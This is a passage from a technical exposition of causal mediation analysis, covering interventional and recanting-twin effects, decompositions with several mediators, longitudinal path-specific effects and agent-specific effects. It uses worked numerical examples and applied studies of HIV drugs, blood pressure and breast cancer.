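We can see what the lottery changes by using the earlier job-search figures, in which 38% of people find work with the booklet and 58% with the workshops. Suppose also that, among people with the same confidence and employment status, symptoms are 5 percentage points less common with the workshops.

| Treatment | Who is in work | Rate of symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Booklet | Those who find work themselves | 36.4% |
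| Booklet | 38%, by lottery | 35.9% |
| Workshops | 38%, by lottery | 27.7% |
| Workshops | 58%, by lottery | 24.9% |
| Workshops | Those who find work themselves | 25.6% |

The interventional direct effect is a reduction of 8.2 points and the indirect effect a reduction of 2.8. They add up to 11.0, but the total effect is a reduction of 10.8. The discrepancy arises because work relieves symptoms most in people who lack confidence, and they are the least likely to find it. A lottery gives them more of the jobs, so symptoms fall by 0.5 points with the booklet and 0.7 with the workshops, even though the number of people in work stays the same. The two interventional effects add up to the effect the workshops would have if a lottery filled the jobs under both treatments.

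The lottery also affects the size of the indirect effect. If the noise terms are independent, these figures are compatible with a total indirect effect of 1.6 to 2.4 points, depending on how many people the workshops discourage. The interventional value of 2.8 is outside that range.

### An indirect effect in nobody

Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, argued that a measure of mediation must be zero if no individual has an indirect effect. He called this the sharp null criterion. An individual has no indirect effect if changing M from M(a*) to M(a) does not change their outcome, whatever the value of A. The natural indirect effect meets the criterion because it is an average of individual effects, but the interventional indirect effect fails it.

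Suppose a leaflet (A) recommends a food supplement (M) that may cure an illness (Y = 1 for recovery). Nobody takes the supplement without the leaflet, and there are two equally common types of people.

| Type | Takes supplement with leaflet | Recovers without supplement | Recovers with supplement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuadable | Yes | No | No |
| Curable | No | No | Yes |

The leaflet cures nobody, so every natural indirect effect is zero. Suppose instead that we draw M at random, without regard to type. With the leaflet, half the population takes the supplement, so drawing from that distribution gives it to half of the curable people, and 25% of the population recovers. If we draw from the distribution without the leaflet, nobody takes the supplement and nobody recovers, so the interventional indirect effect is 0.25.

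Steen and Vansteelandt point out that a path-specific effect depends on whether the people whose mediator responds strongly to the treatment are also those whose outcome responds strongly to the mediator. Drawing the mediator at random removes this information. The resulting effect is the average effect of A on M multiplied by the average effect of M on Y. This calculation failed in the same way for path coefficients.

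If type is known, we can draw M separately within each type. Persuadable people then take the supplement but don't benefit, and curable people never take it, so the effect is zero. If type were a recorded covariate, the 2014 definition would require drawing M this way, because type confounds M and Y. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) explains that interventional effects are defined for groups of people with the same covariates, and natural effects for individuals, so the interventional effect depends on which covariates define the groups.

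In Miles's own example, the covariates can't solve the problem. A person's type is part of the noise term of L, which equals the type under treatment and its opposite without treatment. Adjusting for L within each treatment group therefore removes all confounding, and the formula correctly gives the interventional effect. But L is not a baseline covariate, so the mediator draws don't depend on type. In one version, the treatment raises the share of people with M = 1 from 50% to 90%, and M raises Y by 0.5 on average, but never in the people whose M responds to the treatment. The interventional indirect effect is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, and in other versions it comes arbitrarily close to 0.25 or −0.25.

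Miles considers two ways to fix the problem. The first draws M from people with the same recorded L. This makes the error worse, giving 0.40 in the same example if half the population is treated, because people with the same L are of opposite types in the two treatment groups. The second draws M(a*) from people with the same L(a*). This restores the natural effect, which is again unidentified.

### What defenders say

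VanderWeele and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen anticipated this kind of example in 2017 and said it was confined to "extremely unusual settings". The example requires the treatment to affect M only in people whose outcome does not respond to M. Miles replies that ruling out such examples is an additional assumption, and that even under that assumption the interventional effect can have the wrong sign.

A change to the leaflet example shows this. Suppose the leaflet leads 10% of people to take the supplement, which cures them. Another 50% would take the supplement without the leaflet but not with it, and the supplement has no effect on them. The remaining 40% would recover if they took the supplement, but never do. The leaflet therefore cures 10% of people through the supplement and harms nobody. But the leaflet also lowers the share taking the supplement from 50% to 10%, and the supplement would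 cure half the population. The interventional indirect effect is therefore −0.4 × 0.5 = −0.20.

Some assumptions prevent both errors. For example, if L and M do not interact in their average effect on Y, the interventional indirect effect equals the natural one. The natural effect is then identified too, so there is little reason to use the interventional effect instead.

A better defence is that interventional effects describe what policies would do. Naimi and colleagues objected that no health service could give each woman the exact screening she would have had on hormone therapy. But it could offer screening at the same overall frequency, and an interventional effect would predict the result. In research on inequality, VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson proposed a version that gives a disadvantaged group the mediator distribution of an advantaged group, such as its distribution of schooling.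 This version doesn't require changing anyone's race, and Miles agrees that it is useful for finding ways to reduce disparities.

This reply is convincing when the policy resembles the lottery. In the leaflet example, 0.25 is the correct answer for a programme that gives the supplement to a random half of the population, but not for someone asking what the leaflet does. Even as a policy prediction, the 2.8 points in the job-search example rest on the assumption that employers hire without regard to confidence, which few job programmes could arrange.

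The distinction affects how researchers should word their results. Miles discusses a study of HIV patients in Nigeria in which M is adherence, or how regularly patients take their medication. The estimated indirect effect of one drug combination compared with another was 0.0014, which was not statistically significant. If that were the exact interventional effect, it would mean that treatment failure was 0.14 percentage points more common when patients on one combination had adherence levels drawn from that combination's distribution rather than the other's. Miles says that even this would not be evidence that adherence transmits the drugs' effect in any patient. *Inverse probability weighting-based mediation analysis for microbiome data* uses the same kind of effect in a leukaemia study with a confounder that the exposure affects, so its indirect effects need the same careful wording.

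### Recanting twins

Miles left open whether any useful measure could meet his criteria when A affects L. Díaz (2022), in *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding*, proposed randomising the recanting witness, L, instead of the mediator. Vo, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Recanting twins*, developed the idea and named it. The twin T(a) is a random draw from the distribution of L(a) among people with the same baseline covariates. It replaces L on one of the two routes from L, so the definition of the effect doesn't require both L(a) and L(a*) for the same person.

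The method follows the order given earlier for dividing the total effect, which starts by changing A on the direct path. The effects along A → Y and A → M → Y keep their natural definitions, because they are identified. The other two become

A → L → Y: E[Y(a*, L(a), M(a, T(a)))] − E[Y(a*, L(a*), M(a, T(a)))]

A → L → M → Y: E[Y(a*, T(a*), M(a, L(a)))] − E[Y(a*, T(a*), M(a, L(a*)))].

In each line, the twin stays the same while L changes on the path of interest. These four effects do not always add up to the total effect, so a fifth term covers the remainder. This term is zero when L is not a confounder that A affects, and the twin effects then equal the natural ones.

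Díaz proved that a twin effect is zero if its path has no influence on anyone's outcome, whatever values of A the other paths carry. It also has the right sign if the path's influence has the same direction in everyone, whatever values the other paths carry. In Miles's example, the twin effects along both paths through M are correctly zero.

Under an ordinary structural causal model, identifying the twin effects still requires cross-world independence. Vo and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary if both the treatment and L have separable components. In their example, nicotine makes the brain release the hormone vasopressin (L), which raises blood pressure (M) through the bloodstream and may also contribute to heart attacks (Y) by causing stress through its action on the brain. A trial would have to control the hormone's level separately in the blood and in the brain, which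 is possible only in principle.

### How closely twin effects match natural effects

A twin effect can have the wrong sign when a path helps some people and harms others. In the counterexample of Avin and colleagues, the natural effect of the drug on nausea through pneumonia and antibiotics is 1/6 in model one and 0 in model two, but the twin effect is −1/18 in both. When the direct route uses a twin's pneumonia status, antibiotics affect nausea only if the twin has no pneumonia and the coin lands tails, which has probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The drug lowers the probability of antibiotic use from 2/3 to 1/3, so the probability of nausea falls by 1/6 × 1/3 = 1/18.

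Twin effects also differ from natural ones in the job-search example. The following figures are reductions in symptoms, in percentage points.

| Path | Twin effect | Possible natural effects |
|---|---|---|
| A → L → Y | 2.8 | 1.4 to 2.6 |
| A → L → M → Y | 1.0 | 1.2 to 2.4 |

The natural range for A → L → M → Y is higher than the 0.8 to 1.6 given earlier because A → M now carries a, which makes confidence matter more for finding work. Both twin effects are outside the natural ranges. They suggest that the path through confidence alone matters more, but it actually matters less if the workshops discourage enough people.

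Both pairs of effects add up to 3.8 points, so the fifth term, the remainder, is zero even though L is a recanting witness. Vo and colleagues suggest that researchers may interpret twin effects as natural ones if a statistical test does not reject a remainder of zero. This example shows that doing so can be a mistake even without sampling error.

*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, from July 2026, examines such differences more generally. The two kinds of effect are equal if the outcome model is linear and has no interaction between L and M. They can also be equal when L and M interact, if all the equations have linear forms and A changes L by the same amount in everyone with the same covariates.

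For binary outcomes, the article bounds the difference between a twin effect and its natural counterpart. The upper bound can be very loose. In the job-search example, it is 67 points for the path A → L → Y, although the trial figures imply a difference of at most 1.4.

The article also reports simulations with 320 settings in each scenario. The settings varied the effect of A on L, the effect of L on M, the interaction between L and M, and the correlation between L(0) and L(1). The table shows how often the two kinds of effect disagreed when M was continuous.

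| L | Outcome | Ranking of the four paths | Sign of A → L → Y | Sign of A → L → M → Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Continuous | 37.5% | 8.1% | 18.8% |
| Binary | Continuous | 59.7% | 13.1% | 23.3% |
| Continuous | Binary | 47.8% | 27.5% | 18.4% |
| Binary | Binary | 56.2% | 24.1% | 36.7% |

The article's abstract gives ranges of 15–56% for ranking and 5–43% for sign, which do not match the 59.7% in its detailed results. These percentages depend on the chosen settings, which did not come from real studies, so they do not measure how often researchers would go wrong in practice. Some disagreements were also minor, since effects with opposite signs typically differed by less than 0.05 when L and the outcome were both binary.

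Rankings disagreed more often as the correlation between L(0) and L(1) became more negative, and signs disagreed less often as it became more positive. No trial can measure this correlation. The size of the fifth term, which researchers can estimate, did not predict either kind of disagreement.

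## Several mediators and the many ways to divide a total effect

In the job-search example, the range for the effect along A → L → M → Y depended on whether A → M carried a* or a. To measure a path's effect, we change the value it carries from a* to a while holding each other path at a* or a. Two mediators in sequence create four paths, so each path's effect has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, one for each combination of values on the other three paths.

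### Two correct answers for the same path

In an invented example, training (A) leads farmers to plant an improved seed (L). It also persuades each farmer to buy a bag of fertiliser (M), and farmers with the improved seed buy another bag because the seed responds well to it. All farms follow the same equations, with the harvest Y measured in sacks:

L = A,  M = A + L,  Y = 10 + A + L + M + 2LM.

The harvest is 10 sacks without training. With training, L is 1 and M is 2, so the harvest is 18 sacks and the total effect is 8 sacks. All farms are alike, so we can calculate every nested counterfactual without having to account for hidden confounding.

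To divide the 8 sacks, we start with all four paths carrying "no training" and switch them to "training" one at a time. The table shows the gain from each switch in two different orders.

| Path | Seed before fertiliser | Fertiliser before seed |
|---|---|---|
| A → Y | 1 (first) | 1 (first) |
| A → L → Y | 1 (second) | 5 (last) |
| A → M → Y | 3 (third) | 1 (second) |
| A → L → M → Y | 3 (last) | 1 (third) |
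| Total | 8 | 8 |

In the first order, farmers still use no fertiliser when the harvest responds to the new seed, so it gains 1 sack. In the second, they already use two bags, so the same path adds 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. Both columns are correct and add up to 8, but the path A → L → Y accounts for an eighth of the total in the first and five eighths in the second. Four of the sacks require both seed and fertiliser, and each order adds them to the effect of whichever comes later.

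We can't avoid the choice by measuring every path against the same background, because the path effects may then not add up to the total effect, which is 8 sacks on the farms. If each path carries the training alone, each adds 1 sack, and the sum is 4. If each is the last to switch, they add 1, 5, 3 and 3 sacks, and the sum is 12. Jeffrey Albert and Suchitra Nelson used effects of the first kind in 2011 and reported each as a proportion of their sum. Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2015), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, object that such figures are not proportions of the total effect. On the farms, each path would be reported as 25%, though its 1 sack is 12.5% of the total effect.

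### How many decompositions there are

Daniel and colleagues found that there are 8⁴ = 4,096 ways to choose one version of each of the four effects, and that 24 of these combinations always add up to the total effect. Each of the 24 corresponds to one of the 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 orders in which we can switch the paths. With n mediators in sequence, a path can pass through or skip each mediator, which gives 2ⁿ paths and so (2ⁿ)! decompositions.

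Even with cross-world independence and no hidden common causes, data cannot determine any of the 24 decompositions in full, because L is a recanting witness whenever only one of the two paths through it has switched. Four of the eight versions of the effect are identified for A → Y and four for A → M → Y, but none are identified for either path through L.

If we switch both paths through L together, three parts remain, and we can put them in six orders. All the parts are then identified. *Semiparametric Estimation for Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Causally Ordered Mediators* (Zhou, 2020) generalises this to K mediators. Each arrow leaving A becomes one part, which gives K + 1 parts and (K + 1)! orders.

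| Mediators in sequence | Paths | Versions of each path's effect | Decompositions by path | Decompositions into identified parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 128 | 40,320 | 24 |

Pearl's reverse-transition identity connects the two decompositions for a single mediator. If two mediators don't affect each other, there are only three paths and six decompositions, and all of their parts are identified under the same assumptions.

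### Heavy drinking and blood pressure

The choice of version matters only if there are interactions. Daniel and colleagues estimated all 32 effects (eight versions for each of four paths) in a study of 1,275 men in Izhevsk, Russia. A is heavy drinking (more than 10 litres of pure alcohol in the past year), and Y is systolic blood pressure. L is body mass index (BMI), and M is the level of GGT, a liver enzyme that BMI also affects. They adjusted for age, smoking and socioeconomic status.

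Heavy drinking raised blood pressure by an estimated 7.6 mmHg (95% interval 3.9 to 11.4). Most of the 32 effects depend on the correlation between a man's BMI if he drinks heavily and his BMI if he doesn't. This correlation cannot be estimated from any data, so Daniel and colleagues tried several values. The table gives the range of each effect over its eight versions, in mmHg.

| Path | If the two BMIs correlate perfectly | If they are uncorrelated |
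|---|---|---|
| Neither mediator | 5.07 to 5.25 | 4.88 to 5.26 |
| BMI only | −0.43 to −0.36 | −0.54 to −0.18 |
| GGT only | 2.85 to 3.10 | 2.85 to 3.19 |
| BMI, then GGT | −0.12 to −0.05 | −0.14 to 0.06 |

The choice among the 24 decompositions hardly matters here, because the estimated interactions were weak. Sampling error is a far bigger problem, since the interval for the direct effect runs from about 1.4 to 9 mmHg. Measurement is also a problem, because GGT is a good indicator of how much someone drinks. Daniel and colleagues acknowledge that if some men misreported their drinking, the estimated effect through GGT could include part of the direct effect and so be too large.

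### Treating the mediators as one block

The simplest way to reduce the number of decompositions is to combine L and M into a single mediator with two components. The training then has a direct effect of 1 sack and an effect of 7 sacks through seed and fertiliser together. This does not require knowing whether L affects M or M affects L. L and M may also have a hidden common cause, such as the farmer's wealth, as long as it affects the harvest only through them.

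However, treating seed and fertiliser as a block does not show how much each contributes. The split is also not always unique. If training also taught farmers to apply fertiliser more effectively, A would interact with the block, and there would again be two versions of each effect.

Analysing the mediators separately is a poor substitute because it can count part of the effect twice. Trained farmers would lose 6 of their 18 sacks if they planted the old seed and bought only the one bag of fertiliser that goes with it, and also if they planted the new seed but bought no fertiliser. Two separate studies could therefore report that seed mediates 75% of the 8-sack effect and that fertiliser mediates 75%. Both figures include the path A → L → M → Y and the benefits that require seed and fertiliser together.

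### Switching the arrows in a fixed order

An analyst who knows that L comes before M can use any of the six orders whose parts are identified. If we switch A → Y first, then everything through seed, then A → M → Y, the parts are 1, 4 and 3 sacks. If we switch fertiliser before seed, they are 1, 1 and 6. So even when the parts are identified, their sizes depend on the order chosen, as *Identification, Estimation, and Inference for Sequential Causally Ordered Mediation Pathways* (2026) notes for any number of mediators.

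This approach no longer distinguishes the two paths through L. Daniel and colleagues also consider combining A → L → M → Y with A → M → Y, so that one part contains everything that passes through fertiliser. Only two of the twelve possible effects under this grouping are identified, both of them direct effects. The others still require two values of L at once.

Putting L and M in a fixed order also requires stronger assumptions than treating them as a block. L and M must have no hidden common cause, and the analyst must know which one affects the other, which is often unclear when both are measured at the same time.

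*Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* (2025) contrasts this sequential approach with a "reference-zero" approach, which keeps all other paths at a* for every effect. The direct effect can be the same in both, but the effects through the mediators differ. Only the sequential effects are guaranteed to sum to the total effect.

### Drawing the mediators at random

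Vansteelandt and Daniel (2017), in *Interventional effects for mediation analysis with multiple mediators*, propose effects that don't require knowing how the mediators are related. They extend the interventional effects described earlier. Among people with the same baseline covariates, let G_L(a) and G_M(a) be separate random draws from the distributions of L(a) and M(a), and let G_LM(a) be a draw of both mediators together, which preserves the relationship between them. The effects are

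direct: E[Y(a, G_LM(a*))] − E[Y(a*, G_LM(a*))]

through L: E[Y(a, G_L(a), G_M(a*))] − E[Y(a, G_L(a*), G_M(a*))]

through M: E[Y(a, G_L(a), G_M(a))] − E[Y(a, G_L(a), G_M(a*))].

A fourth term covers the rest of the total effect. It measures the effect of A on Y through changes in the dependence between the mediators, for example changes in which people have a high value of both. In linear models, this term is zero unless A changes the effect of one mediator on the other and L and M interact in their effect on Y.

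These effects require no cross-world assumption, and L and M may have a hidden common cause. There must still be no hidden confounding between the treatment and the outcome, or between the pair of mediators and the outcome. If L affects M, the path A → L → M → Y counts towards the effect through M, whereas the sequential approach counts it towards the effect through L. On the farms, the direct effect is 1 sack, the effect through seed is 1, and the effect through fertiliser is 6.

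The definitions still depend on an order, because L changes while M keeps its distribution under a*, and M then changes with L already at its distribution under a. Reversing the order gives 2 sacks for fertiliser and 5 for seed. For its own mediator effects, *Distributional Causal Mediation via Conditional Generative Modeling* (2026) recommends reporting the results for several plausible orders, or their average, if no order is clearly best.

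Vansteelandt and Daniel applied both approaches to records of 29,580 women in northern England with breast cancer. A is whether the woman lived in an affluent area, L is her age and cancer stage at diagnosis, M is whether she had major surgery, and Y is whether she survived for one year. After adjustment for region and year of diagnosis, one-year survival was 2.8 percentage points higher among women in affluent areas. The figures below are in percentage points and don't add up exactly because of rounding.

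| Part of the difference | Fixed order | Random draws |
|---|---|---|
| Neither mediator | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Age and stage | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Surgery | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Dependence between stage and surgery | not separate | 0.7 |

Surgery may contribute to the gap despite the 0.02. In poorer areas, women with advanced cancer were much less likely to have major surgery than women with early cancer, and this difference was smaller in affluent areas. Vansteelandt and Daniel interpret the last row as the gain in survival if poorer women's surgery depended on age and stage in the same way as richer women's. They warn that the analysis is mainly illustrative and uses simplified variables.

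As in the leaflet example, using random draws can also attribute an effect to a mediator that does not transmit it. When this happens because the two mediators are drawn separately, the dependence term offsets the error, so a report that omits it would be misleading.

### What a "proportion mediated" refers to

Researchers often summarise a mediation analysis by dividing one path's effect by the total effect. This proportion is ambiguous unless they specify what the other paths carry. For A → L → Y on the farms, it is 12.5% if the other paths carry "no training" and 62.5% if they carry "training". The first figure measures what a government would gain by giving seed to untrained farmers who use no fertiliser. The second measures what trained farmers would lose if they had to plant the old seed but still used two bags of fertiliser.

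When comparing a new treatment with a standard one, Daniel and colleagues find it most natural to measure the effect along each path while keeping the other paths as they are under the standard treatment. The resulting proportions of the total effect need not add up to 100%.

If the proportions must add up, we can report the interaction separately. Steen and Vansteelandt describe how to split the total effect into the effect of one group of paths, the effect of the rest, and the interaction between them. For the two fertiliser paths, the parts are 2 sacks from fertiliser, 2 from everything else and 4 from the interaction. We no longer have to choose an order, but the parts still depend on the reference we choose. If we start from trained farms and remove the paths instead, the parts are 6, 6 and −4.

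Another option is to average each path's effect over all 24 orders, which gives 1, 3, 2 and 2 sacks for the paths in the first table. This average is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to share the gains from cooperation. It treats all paths alike and always adds up to the total effect, but Daniel and colleagues know of no intuitive interpretation for it with two or more mediators. They suggest also reporting how much the versions vary. In the example, the 3 sacks for A → L → Y are an average of 1, 3 and 5, depending on how many bags of fertiliser are already in use.

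The same choices arise when the mediators are events that can happen in any order. Deng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Treatment Effects Through Intermediate-Event Pathways with Multi-State Data*, analyse a trial of the diabetes drug liraglutide with 9,340 patients, who could have a cardiovascular event, damage to small blood vessels, both or neither before death. They replace the placebo risk of moving from one state to another with the risk under the drug, for one step or a whole path at a time. Replacing the risk of a first cardiovascular event reduced deaths, while replacing the risks of death itself had no detectable effect. They define each effect with either placebo or the drug as the reference for all other steps, and offer the Shapley average for anyone who needs the effects to add up to the total.

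## Repeated treatments and confounders that treatment affects

When a study follows people over time, the treatment almost always affects some confounder of the mediator and the outcome. People with HIV, for example, take drugs for years, and side effects in the first month can persist into the second, make a patient skip doses and lead the doctor to change the prescription. Even a study that ignores side effects has this problem if it measures adherence twice. Patients who skip doses early on are more likely to skip them later, and the early lapses give the virus time to multiply, so early adherence confounds the effect of later adherence on survival.

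### Two months of treatment

The full version of Shpitser's HIV example has two months of treatment. As before, A is the drug, L is side effects, M is adherence and Y is survival. General health is a hidden cause of L₁, L₂ and Y. The arrows are as follows.

| Variable | Direct causes |
|---|---|
| L₁ | A₁ |
| M₁ | A₁, L₁ |
| A₂ | A₁, L₁, M₁ |
| L₂ | A₁, L₁, A₂ |
| M₂ | A₁, M₁, A₂, L₂ |
| Y | all of the above |

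We want the joint effect of taking the new drug in both months (a₁, a₂) rather than the older one (a₁*, a₂*). Because we set both treatments, the influence of A₁ on A₂ does not contribute to this effect. Shpitser therefore counts only proper paths, which run from one treatment to Y without passing through another. The analyst still has to record L₁ and M₁, because they affected which drug patients actually received in the second month.

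Which variables are recanting witnesses depends on the paths we choose.

| Chosen paths | Recanting witnesses | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Through adherence but not side effects | None | None |
| Through adherence, with or without side effects | L₁ and L₂ | A₁ → L₁ → M₁ → Y is chosen but A₁ → L₁ → Y is not, and likewise for L₂ |
| Through second-month adherence but not side effects | M₁ | A₁ → M₁ → M₂ → Y is chosen but A₁ → M₁ → Y is not |
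| A₁ → M₂ → Y and A₂ → M₂ → Y only | None | None |

A conflict over one treatment is enough to make the joint effect of both treatments unidentifiable.

The first row also depends on the graph having no arrow from M₁ to L₂. Patients who skip doses in the first month may have fewer side effects in the second, which would add this arrow. M₁ would then be a recanting witness, because we would choose A₁ → M₁ → Y but not A₁ → M₁ → L₂ → Y. We can avoid the conflict by choosing both paths, which changes the question slightly. *Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments* uses this approach for any number of treatments and intermediate variables. It assigns each variable a single treatment history, so all paths that begin with the same arrow are chosen or blocked together.

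For the first row, M₁ and M₂ respond to the new drug, while L₁, L₂ and Y respond to the older one. Under cross-world independence, the probability of survival is the sum, over all values of l₁, m₁, l₂ and m₂, of

P(l₁ | a₁*) P(m₁ | a₁, l₁) P(l₂ | a₁*, a₂*, l₁) P(m₂ | a₁, a₂, m₁, l₂) P(Y = 1 | a₁*, a₂*, l₁, m₁, l₂, m₂).

Subtracting the same sum with the older drug in every factor gives the effect.

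Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that side effects do not influence adherence or change how much it helps. The following figures are invented.

| Share taking doses regularly | Older drug | New drug |
|---|---|---|
| First month | 60% | 80% |
| Second month, after a regular first month | 80% | 90% |
| Second month, after an irregular first month | 30% | 50% |

In the second month, 60% of patients take the older drug regularly (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3), compared with 82% for the new one (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5). If taking the drug regularly in the first month adds 10 percentage points to a patient's chance of survival and doing so in the second month adds 20, the effect through adherence is 10 × 0.20 + 20 × 0.22 = 6.4 percentage points.

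With real data, the simplest method is to fit a regression for each factor and multiply the results. Shpitser warns that some combinations of regressions rule out an effect of zero. For example, if an analyst uses a linear regression for Y and a logistic regression for a binary L, both without interactions, the formula for the direct effect can never equal zero. A large enough study would then find a direct effect even if there were none.

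### Smoking, weight and blood pressure

For continuous variables such as body mass index (BMI), the product formula requires estimating a whole distribution at every step, which is hard. *Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects* avoids this with an estimator that works backwards. It first predicts the outcome from all earlier variables, using people whose treatment history matches the one assigned to the outcome. It then treats those predictions as the new outcome and predicts them from earlier variables, using people whose history matches the one assigned to the last intermediate variable, and so on back to the baseline covariates. Finally, it corrects the result with a weighted average of the prediction errors at each step.

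The weights depend on how common a given BMI is among smokers compared with nonsmokers. Bayes' rule gives this ratio from the share of smokers at that BMI and the share overall. If half of all people smoke but only 30% of those with a certain BMI do, that BMI is (0.3/0.5) / (0.7/0.5) = 0.43 times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers. At each intermediate variable, the estimator requires only that either the regression for the outcome or the one for treatment history be correct. A similar rule applies at each new treatment.

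The simulations had two treatments, four intermediate variables and between 500 and 8,000 people, with 1,000 datasets of each size. With correct regressions, the estimator's 95% intervals contained the true value 95% to 96% of the time. With regressions that left out interactions and curves, the bias stayed at about −0.03 at every sample size. Larger samples made the intervals narrower, so with 8,000 people they contained the true value only 88% of the time. The intervals did better with a combination of machine-learning methods, containing the true value 92% of the time for the smaller samples and 94% for the largest.

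The article then applies the estimator to 2,850 people in the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running American study of heart disease. It compares smoking at all four examinations with smoking at none. The table shows the estimated effects on systolic blood pressure in mmHg, with 95% intervals.

| Paths | Simple regressions | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| All | −4.7 (−16.5 to 7.2) | 0.1 (−0.9 to 1.2) |
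| Through BMI | −1.8 (−3.2 to −0.5) | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.1) |
| All others | −2.8 (−14.0 to 8.3) | 0.8 (−0.1 to 1.7) |

Both methods suggest that smoking slightly lowers blood pressure through BMI, as we would expect if smoking keeps people thinner. But one estimate is almost three times the other, and the analysis leaves out everyone who died before the final examination, which is a serious omission in a study of smoking. The listed covariates also leave out diet and exercise, which both affect weight and blood pressure. The article includes a sensitivity analysis for failures of cross-world independence, but that analysis requires the variables on the chosen paths to be discrete, and BMI is continuous.

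### HIV drugs in Nigeria

*Quantifying an Adherence Path-Specific Effect of Antiretroviral Therapy* (Miles, Shpitser and colleagues, 2014) is the most detailed application to HIV. It uses the records of 48,345 adults who began treatment between 2004 and 2010 in a Nigerian programme funded by the US government. Each patient took one of five drug combinations. Every combination included lamivudine or the similar drug emtricitabine, and the table lists the other two drugs.

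| Combination | Patients | Toxicity | Good later adherence | Treatment failure | Risk ratio for failure (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenofovir, efavirenz | 8,059 | 5.0% | 59% | 5.5% | 0.52 (0.05) |
| Zidovudine, efavirenz | 4,969 | 4.9% | 53% | 8.0% | 0.72 (0.07) |
| Zidovudine, nevirapine | 22,105 | 5.8% | 61% | 8.2% | 0.80 (0.05) |
| Stavudine, nevirapine | 3,824 | 5.2% | 40% | 8.3% | 0.92 (0.07) |
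| Tenofovir, nevirapine | 9,395 | 7.7% | 62% | 10.7% | 1 (reference) |

Treatment failure means that the drugs were not suppressing the virus after a year, and a second test at 18 months confirmed this. The risk ratios adjust for age, sex, stage of disease, clinic and other baseline covariates.

Miles and colleagues wanted to know how much of the difference between two combinations was due to one being easier to take. M is good adherence in months 7 to 12, meaning the patient collected enough pills to cover at least 95% of the days. L consists of laboratory signs of toxicity at six months and adherence during the first six months. Toxicity can make patients skip doses and can stop a drug from working properly, so L is a recanting witness for the natural indirect effect. Miles and colleagues therefore estimated the effect along A → M → Y, using the formula from the earlier one-round HIV example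 within groups of patients with the same covariates. The formula holds even if toxicity and treatment failure have hidden common causes, such as the patient's genes or the strain of the virus.

One can imagine a trial that would measure this effect. For part of the study, patients took tenofovir with efavirenz as two pills a day on an empty stomach, and tenofovir with nevirapine as three pills a day without that restriction. A trial could give everyone tenofovir and nevirapine, but give half of them the drugs as two pills to be taken on an empty stomach. The difference in failure rates between the two halves would be the effect along A → M → Y if pill count and meal rules affect only later adherence, and the drugs' chemistry affects everything else.

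In each comparison, Miles and colleagues took the less effective combination as the reference and asked what would happen if patients on it had the later adherence associated with the more effective one. They divided the log risk ratio for this path-specific effect by the log risk ratio for the total effect. Eight of the ten path-specific effects were statistically significant, without correction for multiple testing. Four favoured the more effective combination and four favoured the less effective one.

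Four of the significant results involve stavudine, which has known toxic effects that the records did not include, so Miles and colleagues doubt that those effects are identified. Of the other four, only the result comparing tenofovir with zidovudine, each combined with efavirenz, is positive. Later adherence accounts for about 10% of tenofovir's advantage in that comparison. The total effect is a log risk ratio of about −0.32, and a tenth of that lowers the risk of failure by about 3% in relative terms, or roughly a quarter of a percentage point.

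The other three shares are −5%, −10% and −24%. The −10% is for zidovudine and efavirenz compared with tenofovir and nevirapine, the combination with the best later adherence and the most failures. Patients on tenofovir and nevirapine would have done slightly worse with the other group's adherence, so adherence cannot explain why their combination was less effective.

The negative shares are less certain than they appear from the significance tests. Only 9,931 patients had complete records, and the outcome was missing for 42%, so Miles and colleagues filled in missing values with statistical predictions. With only the complete records, the risk ratio for zidovudine and efavirenz rises from 0.72 to 0.82, and the one for zidovudine and nevirapine falls from 0.80 to 0.63. This reverses the order of the two combinations, and the −24% comes from comparing them. Miles and colleagues give no intervals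 for the shares. They also note that the effect they estimate leaves out adherence in the first six months, which may matter more.

### Effects carried by other agents

The same problem arises when several agents take turns making decisions. Suppose an AI system recommends treatments to a clinician for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The clinician can override any recommendation. The system first recommends treatment C, and the patient later dies. Had it recommended E, the patient would probably have lived. This might be because E is a better treatment, or because the clinician would have responded differently.

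*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) shows that we may not capture the part of the effect that acts through the clinician if we block the direct influence of E on the patient and keep the system's later recommendations as they were. If a clinician looks only at the patient's condition, blocking E's influence on that condition leaves the clinician's decisions unchanged. The measured effect is then zero, even if E would have changed the patient's condition and therefore the clinician's later decisions. If we unblock that influence, the measured effect can be positive even for a clinician who never overrides the system.

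Their alternative combines three scenarios:

1. The system recommends E, and everyone responds naturally.
2. The system recommends C, as it really did, and everyone responds naturally.
3. The system recommends C, but from then on the clinician acts as in the first scenario and the system as in the second.

The clinician-specific effect is the difference in outcome between the third scenario and the second. It cannot be written as an ordinary path-specific effect, which combines only two scenarios.

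The patient's next condition is a recanting witness here. It takes its value under E where it influences the clinician, and its value under C where it influences the outcome. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that the average effect is not identified if the outcome comes more than one step after the action. The effect in a single recorded case is not identified either.

They solve this with an assumption called noise monotonicity. Each variable's values must be ordered, and a higher noise term must never lead to a lower value, whatever values the variable's direct causes take. This resembles rank preservation but also works for variables with only a few values. Suppose that under C, 30% of patients get worse, 40% stay the same and 30% improve, while under E the shares are 10%, 40% and 50%. If we rank patients by their noise term, those who stay the same under C are between the 30th and 70th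 percentiles, and those who improve under E are above the 50th. The two groups overlap between the 50th and 70th percentiles, so 20% of patients would stay the same under C and improve under E.

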